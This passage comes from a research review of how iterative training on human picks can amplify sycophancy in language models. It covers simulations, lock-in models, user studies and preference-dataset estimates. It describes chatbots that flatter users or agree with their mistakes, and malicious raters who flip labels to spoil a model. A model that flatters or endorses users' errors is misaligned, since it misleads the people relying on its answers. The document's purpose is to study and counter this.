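They illustrated the result with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and simulated users chose 2,500 of them for retraining. When these users preferred images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the users preferred images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A preference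 for confident-sounding answers could similarly change which topics a language model talks about, even if nobody selects answers by topic.

### Mixing in reference data

Developers rarely train on picks alone. They can add data from a source that stays the same, such as human writing or samples from the original model. If a fraction a of each round's data comes from such a reference, in which 20% of replies agree, the rule becomes

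p' = 0.2a + (1−a) × p[1 + (1−p)(2w−1)]

Agreement now settles where the pull of the reference data balances the push of the picks. With w = 0.62, it settles at these levels:

| Reference share of the data | Agreement in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 24.5% |

When half of the training data is fresh reference data, agreement stays within five points of its starting level. Halving the data from the loop reduces the damage by far more than half, because each round's picks build on less accumulated change. The result also depends on K. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for where the process settles when preferences are fixed and K is very large. With the same half share of reference data, the formula gives agreement of about 32%.

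Ferbach and colleagues prove two results about such mixtures. The average of exp(reward) stays above its starting value, so users still get more of what they like. The distance from the reference also stays bounded if the reference share exceeds (K−1)/K. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, where two thirds of the images were real, the classes stayed roughly equal in proportion while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

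The bound requires more than half the data to come from the reference when people choose between two outputs, and more than three quarters when they choose among four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that above this threshold the loop converges from any starting point. Whether it always converges below the threshold is an open question. The half share in the table is exactly at the threshold for two outputs. With only two kinds of reply, though, the rule has a single resting point and moves steadily towards it for every share listed.

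Reference data keeps the model close to the reference, whether or not the reference is accurate. If the added replies agree with mistaken users 20% of the time, no amount of them will bring agreement below 20%. Replies that always correct the user reduce agreement much more. At a 10% share they hold it to 55%, and at 20% or more they eventually eliminate it.

*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models trained on their own output keep their quality better when data accumulates than when each round's data replaces the last. Keeping old data also slows selection. If each round adds one equal batch of picks to everything collected so far, agreement in the example reaches 29% after ten rounds instead of 74%. It keeps rising after that because nothing in the accumulated data favours correction, but it rises more slowly each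 round.

### When the people choosing disagree

The growth law assumes that one reward describes everyone. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, instead assume that a fraction of the picks comes from malicious users hired by a competitor to spoil the model. Ordinary users' expected reward still rises if the malicious users' tastes are positively correlated with theirs, but it may fall if the correlation is negative.

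A minority of raters with a consistent bias, even without malice, can reverse the outcome where an equally large careless minority cannot. Suppose most raters favour corrections, so that agreement wins only 38% of their comparisons, while the other 20% of raters always pick the reply that agrees. Agreement then wins 50.2% of all comparisons and slowly takes over. If those 20% chose at random, agreement would win only 40%, and corrections would still spread, a little more slowly.

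Wei and Zhang's experiments show the same contrast. With unaltered preference labels, a CIFAR-10 model gradually produced more of the classes that users liked best. Randomly changing 20% of the labels weakened this trend, though results varied widely between runs. When an algorithm chose which 20% to flip, the model ended up producing mostly the least popular classes. Adding real images moved the output back towards the mix of classes in the real data, but did not realign it with users' preferences.

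Zhao and colleagues study honest disagreement by adding random variation to the appeal of each output. With enough reference data, the loop still converges and small changes in the rewards have only small effects, but without reference data they can have very large ones. If two answers are almost tied, a tiny shift in their rewards decides which one eventually replaces all other answers.

Their model draws the variation independently for each output, so a user who enjoys flattery in one reply may dislike it in the next. The result can be different if each user's tastes are fixed. Suppose 60% of users always pick an agreeing reply when one is available, and 40% always pick a correction. When users choose between two replies, they pick agreement in 60% of mixed pairs, and correction disappears over repeated rounds. When they choose among four, most sets contain both kinds, so most users can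 pick the kind they prefer. The shares then settle at about 68% agreement and 32% correction. Offering more choices speeds up selection when everyone wants the same thing, but it can preserve variety when people want different things.

### Models that learn from one another

Text from one company's model often ends up in another's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's. With a large enough share of real data, the pair settles at a single stable point, as a model training alone would.

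However, more human selection does not always help both models in such a pair. In one of their simulations, they increased the share of human-picked data for the first model. When the link between the models was weak, both models satisfied their own users better. When it was strong, the first model improved but the second got worse, because it absorbed changes that suited the first model's users. The simulated models are simple numerical ones, so the mechanism is clear, but the results give little indication of how large the effect is between real companies' products.

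### Repetition without selection

If judges like two answers equally, selection gives neither an advantage. The K = 2 rule leaves every share unchanged when w = 0.5, and Reflection AI's growth equation keeps a behaviour without a reward advantage at its starting level. Sampling noise still moves the shares, and these changes carry over because each round samples from the shares that the previous round slightly altered.

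*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes such training as a random walk that would stop moving only with infinitely many samples. The Wright-Fisher model, which biologists use to describe genetic drift, also fits this process. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains that in a finite population, one variant eventually replaces all the others by chance.

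Suppose the model starts at 20% agreement and each successor learns from 200 replies. The share is typically off by about three percentage points after one round and about nine after ten. The errors raise the share as often as they lower it, so the average over many loops stays at 20%. Eventually, agreement reaches 100% in one loop in five and falls to zero in the other four. With 10,000 replies per round, the typical error after ten rounds is 1.3 points. Selection with a gap of 0.5 and a moving reference moves the share by 77 points over the same ten rounds, always in the same direction.

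Diversity, measured as the probability that two random answers differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, where n is the number of samples. With 200 samples, it halves in about 138 rounds. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that very little fresh data stops this loss. As long as real samples are a minority, adding m of them per round preserves a fraction 2m/(2m+1) of the real data's diversity, regardless of the number of model-written samples. One real sample per round preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95%. Preserving rare answers takes more real samples, because an answer that makes up one in 10,000 real samples will seldom appear in a batch of ten.

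Selection is much harder to counter than sampling noise. If 10 of 200 replies are real (5%), the earlier table shows that agreement would still climb to 84%. Ten in a million would make no noticeable difference. Fresh samples counter selection according to their proportion, whereas their number is what matters for sampling noise. A developer who adds just enough human data to keep the output varied may therefore still have a model that is growing more sycophantic.

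Real networks also don't copy their training data in a perfectly neutral way. Gilestro found that some text-like sequence models spread probability onto items they had never seen, which slowed the loss of variety. An image model instead exaggerated whatever was already common. When trained only on its own output, it went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, even though nobody was choosing among them. With about 10% real data, it kept producing all thirty. So a trait's growth over repeated rounds doesn't prove that judges reward it.

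### Where real training departs from these rules

The proofs about picking assume that each new model reproduces its training distribution perfectly, and the growth law assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum. Wei and Zhang list this among the limitations of their analysis. Limited training time and the quirks of gradient methods change the speed. In Reflection AI's equation, the log-odds grow in proportion to p(1−p), so growth slows as one kind of answer becomes dominant. Each halving of the remaining corrections then takes twice as long as the last, whereas under the exact law every halving of a small share takes about the same time. Corrections would become rare in both cases, but developers would have longer to notice in the slower one.

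The rewards are unlikely to stay fixed either. Developers retrain reward models on answers from the latest policy, so each policy affects the rewards for later ones. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those answers can make the error worse. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. In the experiments of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, by contrast, fresh judgments narrowed the gap between reward models and judges. Retraining probably helps when new judgments can correct the reward model's errors.

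Preferences may also change as people get used to what models write, and Wei and colleagues include this possibility in their full model. Even if preferences stay constant, Δ can change because it is an average over the replies the model currently gives. A model that has learned to agree more tactfully may get a larger reward for it, while blunt agreement with a dangerous mistake may provoke complaints and shrink the gap. Developers also change the data, the instructions to raters and the reward between releases, and any of these changes can reverse the sign of Δ. The figure of 97% after ten rounds is for a process in which nobody intervenes.

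## What if the model changes the people who judge it?

A patient whose chatbot has agreed with their every medical guess may react worse to a correction than a patient who is used to being corrected. If people's preferences gradually shift towards what the model already gives them, training changes the judges as well as the answers. The reward gap Δ, which was constant in the earlier calculations, then varies too and may change sign.

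### Tastes that follow the output

Wei and colleagues model this by extending the loop in which a model retrains on users' picks from K outputs. After each retraining, users' tastes take a small step towards the average of what the model now produces:

new taste = (1 − a) × old taste + a × average output

The adaptation rate a sets the size of the step. The paper's symbol for it is β, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure. Users' tastes and the model's outputs are both lists of numbers, with one number for each feature, such as tone or topic. An output's reward measures how well its list matches the users' list.

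With only two kinds of reply, a single number u can describe the users' taste for agreement. An agreeing reply earns u and a correction earns 1 − u, so Δ = 2u − 1. Suppose users start at u = 0.4, a mild taste for correction, and adapt at a rate of 0.1. If K is very large, each round adds Δ to the log-odds of agreement. The table shows two models that start with the same users but different habits.

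| Rounds | Agreement, starting at 60% | Users' taste u | Agreement, starting at 80% | Users' taste u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.40 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.43 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.37 | 86% | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.16 | 99.9% | 0.86 |

In the second run, agreement falls at first because the users still prefer corrections. But most of what they read agrees with them, and by the fourth round their taste has passed 0.5. From then on they select for agreement, which moves their taste further toward agreement. If their taste had stayed fixed, agreement would have dropped to 7% after twenty rounds.

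Wei and colleagues prove that when the loop contains no outside data, any output can end up in this position. Once the model produces only one output, users' tastes come to match it exactly, which gives it the highest possible reward. Another output that appears in a few samples gets a lower reward, so its share shrinks every round. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. The only exception is an output with identical features, which users can't tell apart from the winner.

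Their proof guarantees lock-in only when a reply starts with a large advantage. In the two-reply example, the guarantee requires that agreement start with a share above 87.5% and that users already like it. The run that started at 80% with users who preferred corrections still locked in, so a smaller advantage can be enough.

The winner depends on the starting point because the model has no term for accuracy. We can add one by giving corrections a fixed bonus m, which represents users checking what they read. The gap becomes 2u − 1 − m. If m is less than 1, agreement can still lock in, but it needs a bigger head start. If m is more than 1, corrections win from any starting point. Head starts therefore matter most on questions that people rarely check.

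### What reference data does to the outcome

Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data in each round, the model and its users settle at the same outcome wherever they began. If half of each round's data comes from a source in which 20% of replies agree, both runs in the table end at about 13.5% agreement. With only a tenth from that source, two outcomes remain possible, at about 3% and 84% agreement.

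The formal guarantee would require much more than this, over 99% reference data in the example, because the proof adds up worst cases. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that smaller amounts work in practice, and their experiments support this.

In the main experiment, an image model trained on CIFAR-10 produced 10,000 images per round, and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes picked 5,000 for retraining. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in twenty rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output. With 90% real images in each batch, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. With 50% real images, aeroplanes levelled off at around half of the output. The share of aeroplanes rose more slowly with a second type of image model, reaching 58 to 59% after ten rounds in each of three runs.

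They repeated the test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news in four categories. Users who preferred sport drove sports stories above 90% within ten rounds, and the same happened with users who preferred science and technology. The text results were noisier. GPT-2 did not produce the four categories equally even when it trained only on a balanced mix.

These experiments are better evidence about selection than about changing tastes. The adaptation rate was 0.01, so in twenty rounds tastes could move at most 18% of the way towards the output, and the winner was always the class that users wanted from the start. None of the runs tested whether a model's usual output can convert users who began with the opposite preference. When Wei and colleagues raised the rate to 0.3, aeroplanes came to dominate the output more slowly. Users' tastes first broadened towards the model's still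 varied output, and returned to aeroplanes only as aeroplanes became common. Impressionable users can therefore delay lock-in if the model starts out balanced.

The choice of reference data also matters. Wei and colleagues computed the mix that would keep four vulnerable classes above 8% each with the least reference data, and it consisted almost entirely of those four classes. This mix kept all four above 8% when it filled a third of each batch, while an evenly balanced mix left all four below 8% even when it filled half.

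### Beliefs that come back as evidence

People may also change what they believe. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), lock-in means that an idea becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. The hypothesis is that people and language models will confirm each other's beliefs until a population settles on false ones.

The paper's formal version has one AI system and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each user takes a noisy private measurement. The AI combines the users' current beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and announces the result. Users then combine the announcement, weighted by λ₂, with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs. The AI makes the same mistake about the users' beliefs.

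To see the consequence, follow one old measurement around the loop. The AI takes it in with weight λ₁ and passes it to all N − 1 users, who each accept it with weight λ₂. One trip multiplies its total weight by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the echo fades, new measurements accumulate, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so chance errors in the earliest measurements determine the final belief, and users grow increasingly certain of it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the truth in this case is zero.

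With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in each direction are enough to reach the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak condition. But this calculation assumes that the AI adds up its users' beliefs as separate evidence. If it averages them, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and lock-in requires λ₂ above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount each voice more heavily in a larger group, so a huge user base doesn't make lock-in automatic.

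The researchers also simulated the loop using language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an expert who could read all their opinions. The simulated people consulted the expert and revised their views. Over 200 rounds on a question about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, an initially split population converged near one extreme. Opinions on three other topics also converged near one end of the scale or the other. These results are suggestive at best, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, no new facts entered the debate, and the convergence may partly reflect the biases of the one model that played every part.

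### Did people's messages become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had over roughly a year on a site that offered access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

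If newer models feed users' own ideas back to them, variety should start falling faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, though results for the last change to GPT-3.5 were mixed. Among the most active 1% of users, all six variants of the analysis linked version changes to falling variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

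The overall trends are less consistent. Over the year, GPT-4 users raised a narrower range of value-laden concepts, while GPT-3.5 users raised a wider one. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence partial support, which seems right. Slow shifts in who uses the site do not easily explain sudden changes at release dates, but a new version could also change what people find the model useful for. A narrower range of topics is also very different from a shared false belief.

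### What agreeable AI does to its users

Experiments can test whether agreement changes people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour and half to one that didn't. After eight exchanges, the endorsed group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read an invented conflict and one AI reply.

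Participants nonetheless rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again. A later version of the work appeared in *Science*. According to The Decoder, the effect persisted when replies had a machine-like tone or were labeled as AI-written.

The ratings show that people already like agreement, so selection can favor it. They don't show that exposure makes people like it more, as the coupled model requires. The change in conviction is closer to evidence of this, since someone who has just become surer of being right will probably resist the next correction more. But Cheng and colleagues did not then offer their participants a correction and record how they rated it.

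Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a longer trial, following 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with an agreeable chatbot in twelve sessions, while others had a neutral chatbot, a challenging one or none. Users of the agreeable chatbot came to see it as nearly as good a source of advice as friends and family. Compared with the neutral group, the gap they saw in quality between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

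In a separate experiment in the same paper, people who had just had one agreeable conversation expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it is the kind of shift that the coupled model assumes.

Other results suggest that people's preferences don't keep shifting. The preference for the agreeable chatbot as an adviser appeared early in the trial and then held steady. Three weeks of agreement had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. Agreement seems to make people more certain about a particular dispute without making them less open to correction in general.

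### Users who tire of it or fight back

Users who notice flattery and start to dislike it would counteract its reinforcement. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users spotted flattery from stock phrases, such as praise for a "beautiful" question. Others tested the chatbot with a deliberately bad business idea or gave a rival chatbot the same prompt. One user abandoned a project after concluding that the encouragement behind it had been empty.

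Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10.0% was positive. The positive comments often came from people who valued the support in a hard time. The figures are rough because they were counted by matching lists of words. People who post about flattery are also more likely than most to have noticed it. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, argues that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

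People can tire of a model's style without detecting flattery. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous and geared towards bonding with the user. People readily accept this style, though it is not the same as agreeing with mistakes. In the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was only 4 points, because participants had come to find the warmer models less engaging and the reserved ones more engaging.

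Very strong warmth was less popular than moderate warmth from the start, so selection on these ratings would stop increasing warmth at a moderate level. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat below the most popular level, so users would still have rated a warmer one higher.

As the warm models became less engaging, however, their users felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more interested in future AI companionship than users of the reserved models. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, too, most ratings of individual sessions stayed flat or fell slightly, but users felt increasingly understood.

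### Which force is stronger?

Over a few weeks, people tire of a pleasing style, which shrinks its advantage but doesn't reverse it. The warm models still led after four weeks, but their lead was falling by about a third of a point per session and would have vanished within about eleven more sessions if the trend had continued. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Participants had only three exchanges with each chatbot, too few to tire of its style.

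The balance also depends on what developers record. If they train on ratings from people who have used a model for weeks, the reward will fall as those people tire of it. Ratings from single conversations miss this decline, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate long-term approval. Counting how often people return could be even worse, because people may come back to a chatbot they enjoy less.

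Resentment does not reliably show up in the training data either. Users in Noshin and colleagues' sample wrote custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, skipped over the compliments, switched to rivals or stopped confiding in chatbots. The developer gets no sign of disapproval from users who skip the compliments, and no further feedback from those who leave. If 55% of users prefer agreement at first and a tenth of the others leave each round, 67% of the remaining users prefer agreement after five rounds. These departures strengthen the selection for agreement unless the developer treats them as a warning. A public outcry is harder to miss, like the one before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o.

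Wei and colleagues' model contains no tiring. They sketch several extensions, including users who adapt more cautiously, groups with different tastes and random exposure, but in all of them tastes are drawn towards what the model produces on average. To include tiring, the reward for a style must fall as it becomes familiar. In the two-reply example, let f be a running average of how often recent replies agreed, and let c be the strength of tiring. The gap becomes

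Δ = (2u − 1) − c × (2f − 1)

When agreement has taken over and both u and f have reached 1, the gap is 1 − c. If c is below 1, agreement stays dominant, but by a smaller margin. If c is above 1, corrections recover and neither kind of reply can stay dominant. If tiring also sets in more slowly than tastes adapt, the shares can swing back and forth. The warm models' lead shrank but stayed positive over four weeks, which corresponds to a c below 1 for at least that period.

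A realistic model would need a separate c for each feature, because people may tire of compliments without tiring of being told they are right. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang tested combinations of praise and agreement on 224 people. When the chatbot's tone was neutral, people took its agreement as authentic and trusted it more. If people tire of praise but not of neutrally worded agreement, repeated training would remove the compliments that users complain about and keep the agreement. The flu patient would then get a number of days in a plain, professional tone and have less reason than before to suspect flattery.

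## Do people accept agreeable answers more readily than accurate ones?

Repeated training lowers accuracy only on prompts where judges tend to reward inaccurate answers more than accurate ones. The earlier examples assumed a reward gap Δ of 0.5, either for or against agreement. Several large datasets of human choices now allow rough estimates of the real gap.

### Early evidence from Anthropic

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examines 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive they were. The researchers fitted a formula to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The formula correctly predicted 71% of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained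 on the same data.

With all other features equal, truthful replies and replies that matched the user's beliefs were each more likely to win. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 0.24.

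A second experiment compared agreeable replies with accurate ones. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

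When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing reply won 95% of the time. The agreeing replies had an advantage, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Still, the contrast with explained corrections suggests the explanation matters a great deal. A reply that tells the flu patient only that antibiotics don't kill viruses may lose to a fluent wrong answer, but one that also explains how viruses differ from bacteria has a good chance of winning.

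### Three datasets with different margins

Agreement is often the right response, for example when a patient says that antibiotics do nothing for flu. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. Their grader, a language model, gives each claim in the user's message a label such as valid, invalid or contested. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

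The Meta researchers applied this grader to about 42,000 examples from three datasets. The margins below are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
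| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are positive but small, and ties are the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery describes human preference data poorly, because people often favour agreement most where it is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena. The largest margin in the table, 23.4 points, comes from Arena users who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as that a friend who forgot a birthday must be malicious.

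The datasets differ in who judges and what they judge. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Annotators in five countries chose among four replies for Community Alignment, a dataset for studying differences in values. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contain a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Claims about the user's character or abilities are much more common in Community Alignment.

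Arena also has the most users who signal that they don't want to be contradicted, and such users generally favor agreement more than others do. Arena users who made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement slightly preferred a challenge, by 3.5 points. High stakes did not reliably make people more careful. From low to high stakes, the margin in favor of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

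Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena voter may pick whichever reply they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. The Arena result also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. But the datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference matters.

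The margin in Community Alignment was small on average but varied somewhat by type of claim. Among American annotators, it was 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, like the flu patient's, and 3.4 on valid ones. The 10.1 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 375 pairs, or about 125 choices.

### How often wrong agreement wins

The pairs that matter most for accuracy are those in which one reply agrees when it shouldn't and the other doesn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that the preferred reply is the offending one only slightly more often than the rejected reply is, by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. These differences are small partly because the two replies get the same verdict in 80 to 87% of pairs. If we leave those pairs out, the preference is easier to see:

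| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred reply agrees wrongly | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected reply agrees wrongly | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Wins for wrong agreement | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Implied reward gap | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Wrong agreement after ten rounds | 86% | 68% | 23% |

The implied gap is the Bradley-Terry reward difference that would produce the win rate. The last row shows its effect on a model that starts at 20% agreement and trains with β = 1 and a moving reference. Even a 55% win rate would make agreement the usual reply after ten rounds if nobody intervened, whereas the Community Alignment annotators' preferences would hardly change the model.

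The gaps are rough estimates because the calculation treats all prompts alike, and replies that wrongly agreed may have won for other reasons, such as being longer. The grader also makes mistakes, which make the gaps look smaller than they are if the mistakes are random. Two other language models repeated the grading, and both found positive overall margins in every dataset. But any two graders gave the same answer only 54 to 61% of the time when judging which of two replies was more agreeable or whether they tied.

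### What accuracy is worth to voters

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 128,000 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much accuracy, length, formatting and tone each contributed to a user's vote. A language model scored the accuracy of each reply from 0 to 10.

Accuracy had the largest effect, mainly because users reject serious errors. All else equal, the average user picks a reply that scores 7 for accuracy over one that scores 3 in 73% of votes, and almost never picks one that scores 0. But a perfectly accurate reply beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time.

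Length can outweigh that smaller difference. A reply one standard deviation longer than another (roughly three times as long) wins 60% of the time. Based on the sum of the estimated effects, a long reply that scores 7 should beat a perfect reply of ordinary length in about 52% of votes, and a long reply that scores 6 should roughly tie with it. Selection on such votes would remove blatant errors quickly but could let small ones spread if they came with extra detail.

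Tone matters much less. A positive tone raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point, and tentative wording lowers it by two or three. The study did not measure agreement with the user, so it can't show how often voters would give up accuracy for agreement.

Users vary widely in how much weight they give accuracy, and an estimated 16% give it none. This figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, but the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer them. Fradkin and colleagues also treat every vote as separate, so they can't distinguish a person who never cares about accuracy from one who ignores it on some prompts. Some of the apparent indifference may come from errors in the accuracy scores.

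Like careless raters, users who ignore accuracy only slow selection for it, unless they consistently favour something that tends to accompany errors.

In a simulation, the researchers also let a service choose among the replies of ten models according to each user's tastes. Users would prefer the replies it chose to those of the most popular model 65% of the time. However, the chosen models averaged 63 on an index of seven benchmarks, compared with 70 for the most popular model. Accuracy may have fallen less than this suggests, since the service chose individual replies and most users' tastes included accuracy.

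### The most helpful advice is not the favourite

In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice, which came in eight formats. Advice raised their accuracy from 56% to 72% on average. Step-by-step explanations raised it by 22 points but ranked only third in preference. According to the paper's discussion, these explanations helped most, although elsewhere in the paper a plain statement of the evidence ranks first. Participants' favourite format surrounded the evidence with distracting context, and its 10-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

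Participants also became more confident after every format, including those that didn't significantly improve their accuracy. A developer who chose a format based on satisfaction or confidence could therefore pick the wrong one.

The study is small, with only five claims per format. The format in third place also did not rank significantly differently from three others, including the plain evidence. And because 26 of the 40 claims were false, advice that merely made people suspicious could have raised their scores. Participants said they wanted short advice and disliked questions, whereas Arena voters prefer longer replies. People with an hour to get through 40 claims have good reason to value speed, so the least resisted format probably depends on the task as well as the person.

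Judges may not see agreement as a fault. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants rated agreeable models as less biased. People's choices also don't always reflect a settled view, but training reinforces them either way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistent annotators err in particular directions, so their errors don't cancel out. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

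### How biased choices become a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues work out when people's tendency to choose agreeable replies produces a positive reward gap. Only mixed pairs, where one reply agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, allow a direct comparison of agreement with correction.

Let P be the probability that the agreeing reply wins a given mixed pair. The bias statistic B is the average of

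log(P / (1−P))

over all mixed pairs. Theorem 4 assumes that the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. Δ is then positive exactly when B is positive. The proof shows that the two are in fact equal. To reproduce the judges' choices, the reward model must separate the replies in each pair by the log-odds of a win, and the average of these differences is the difference between the average rewards.

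Averaging log-odds gives lopsided results a lot of weight, so a few dangerous replies could make the average gap negative in the earlier example.

In principle, Δ can be negative however often agreement wins, but at high win rates this requires implausible judgments. If agreement won 90% of mixed pairs, Δ could be negative only if some agreeing replies won less than once in a billion billion tries, and people misclick more often than that. If every agreeing reply wins between 2% and 98% of the time, agreement can win at most about 60% of mixed pairs while Δ is negative. For example, if 28% of agreeing replies win 2% of the time and the rest win 81%, agreement wins 59% of mixed pairs but has the lower average reward.

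Wrong agreement wins 50 to 58% of comparisons in the three datasets, which is below this limit. The average gap could therefore be negative, and the implied gaps in the table could have the wrong sign. To find out, researchers would need to measure the margin by which agreement loses, which requires many judgments of the same pair.

Theorem 5 covers choices that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, such as circular ones. In a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, an agreeing reply beats one correction 98% of the time, that correction beats a second correction 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing reply 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. With another agreeing reply added, B is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a Δ of −0.07.

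The theorem limits how far apart the two can be:

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1−δ))

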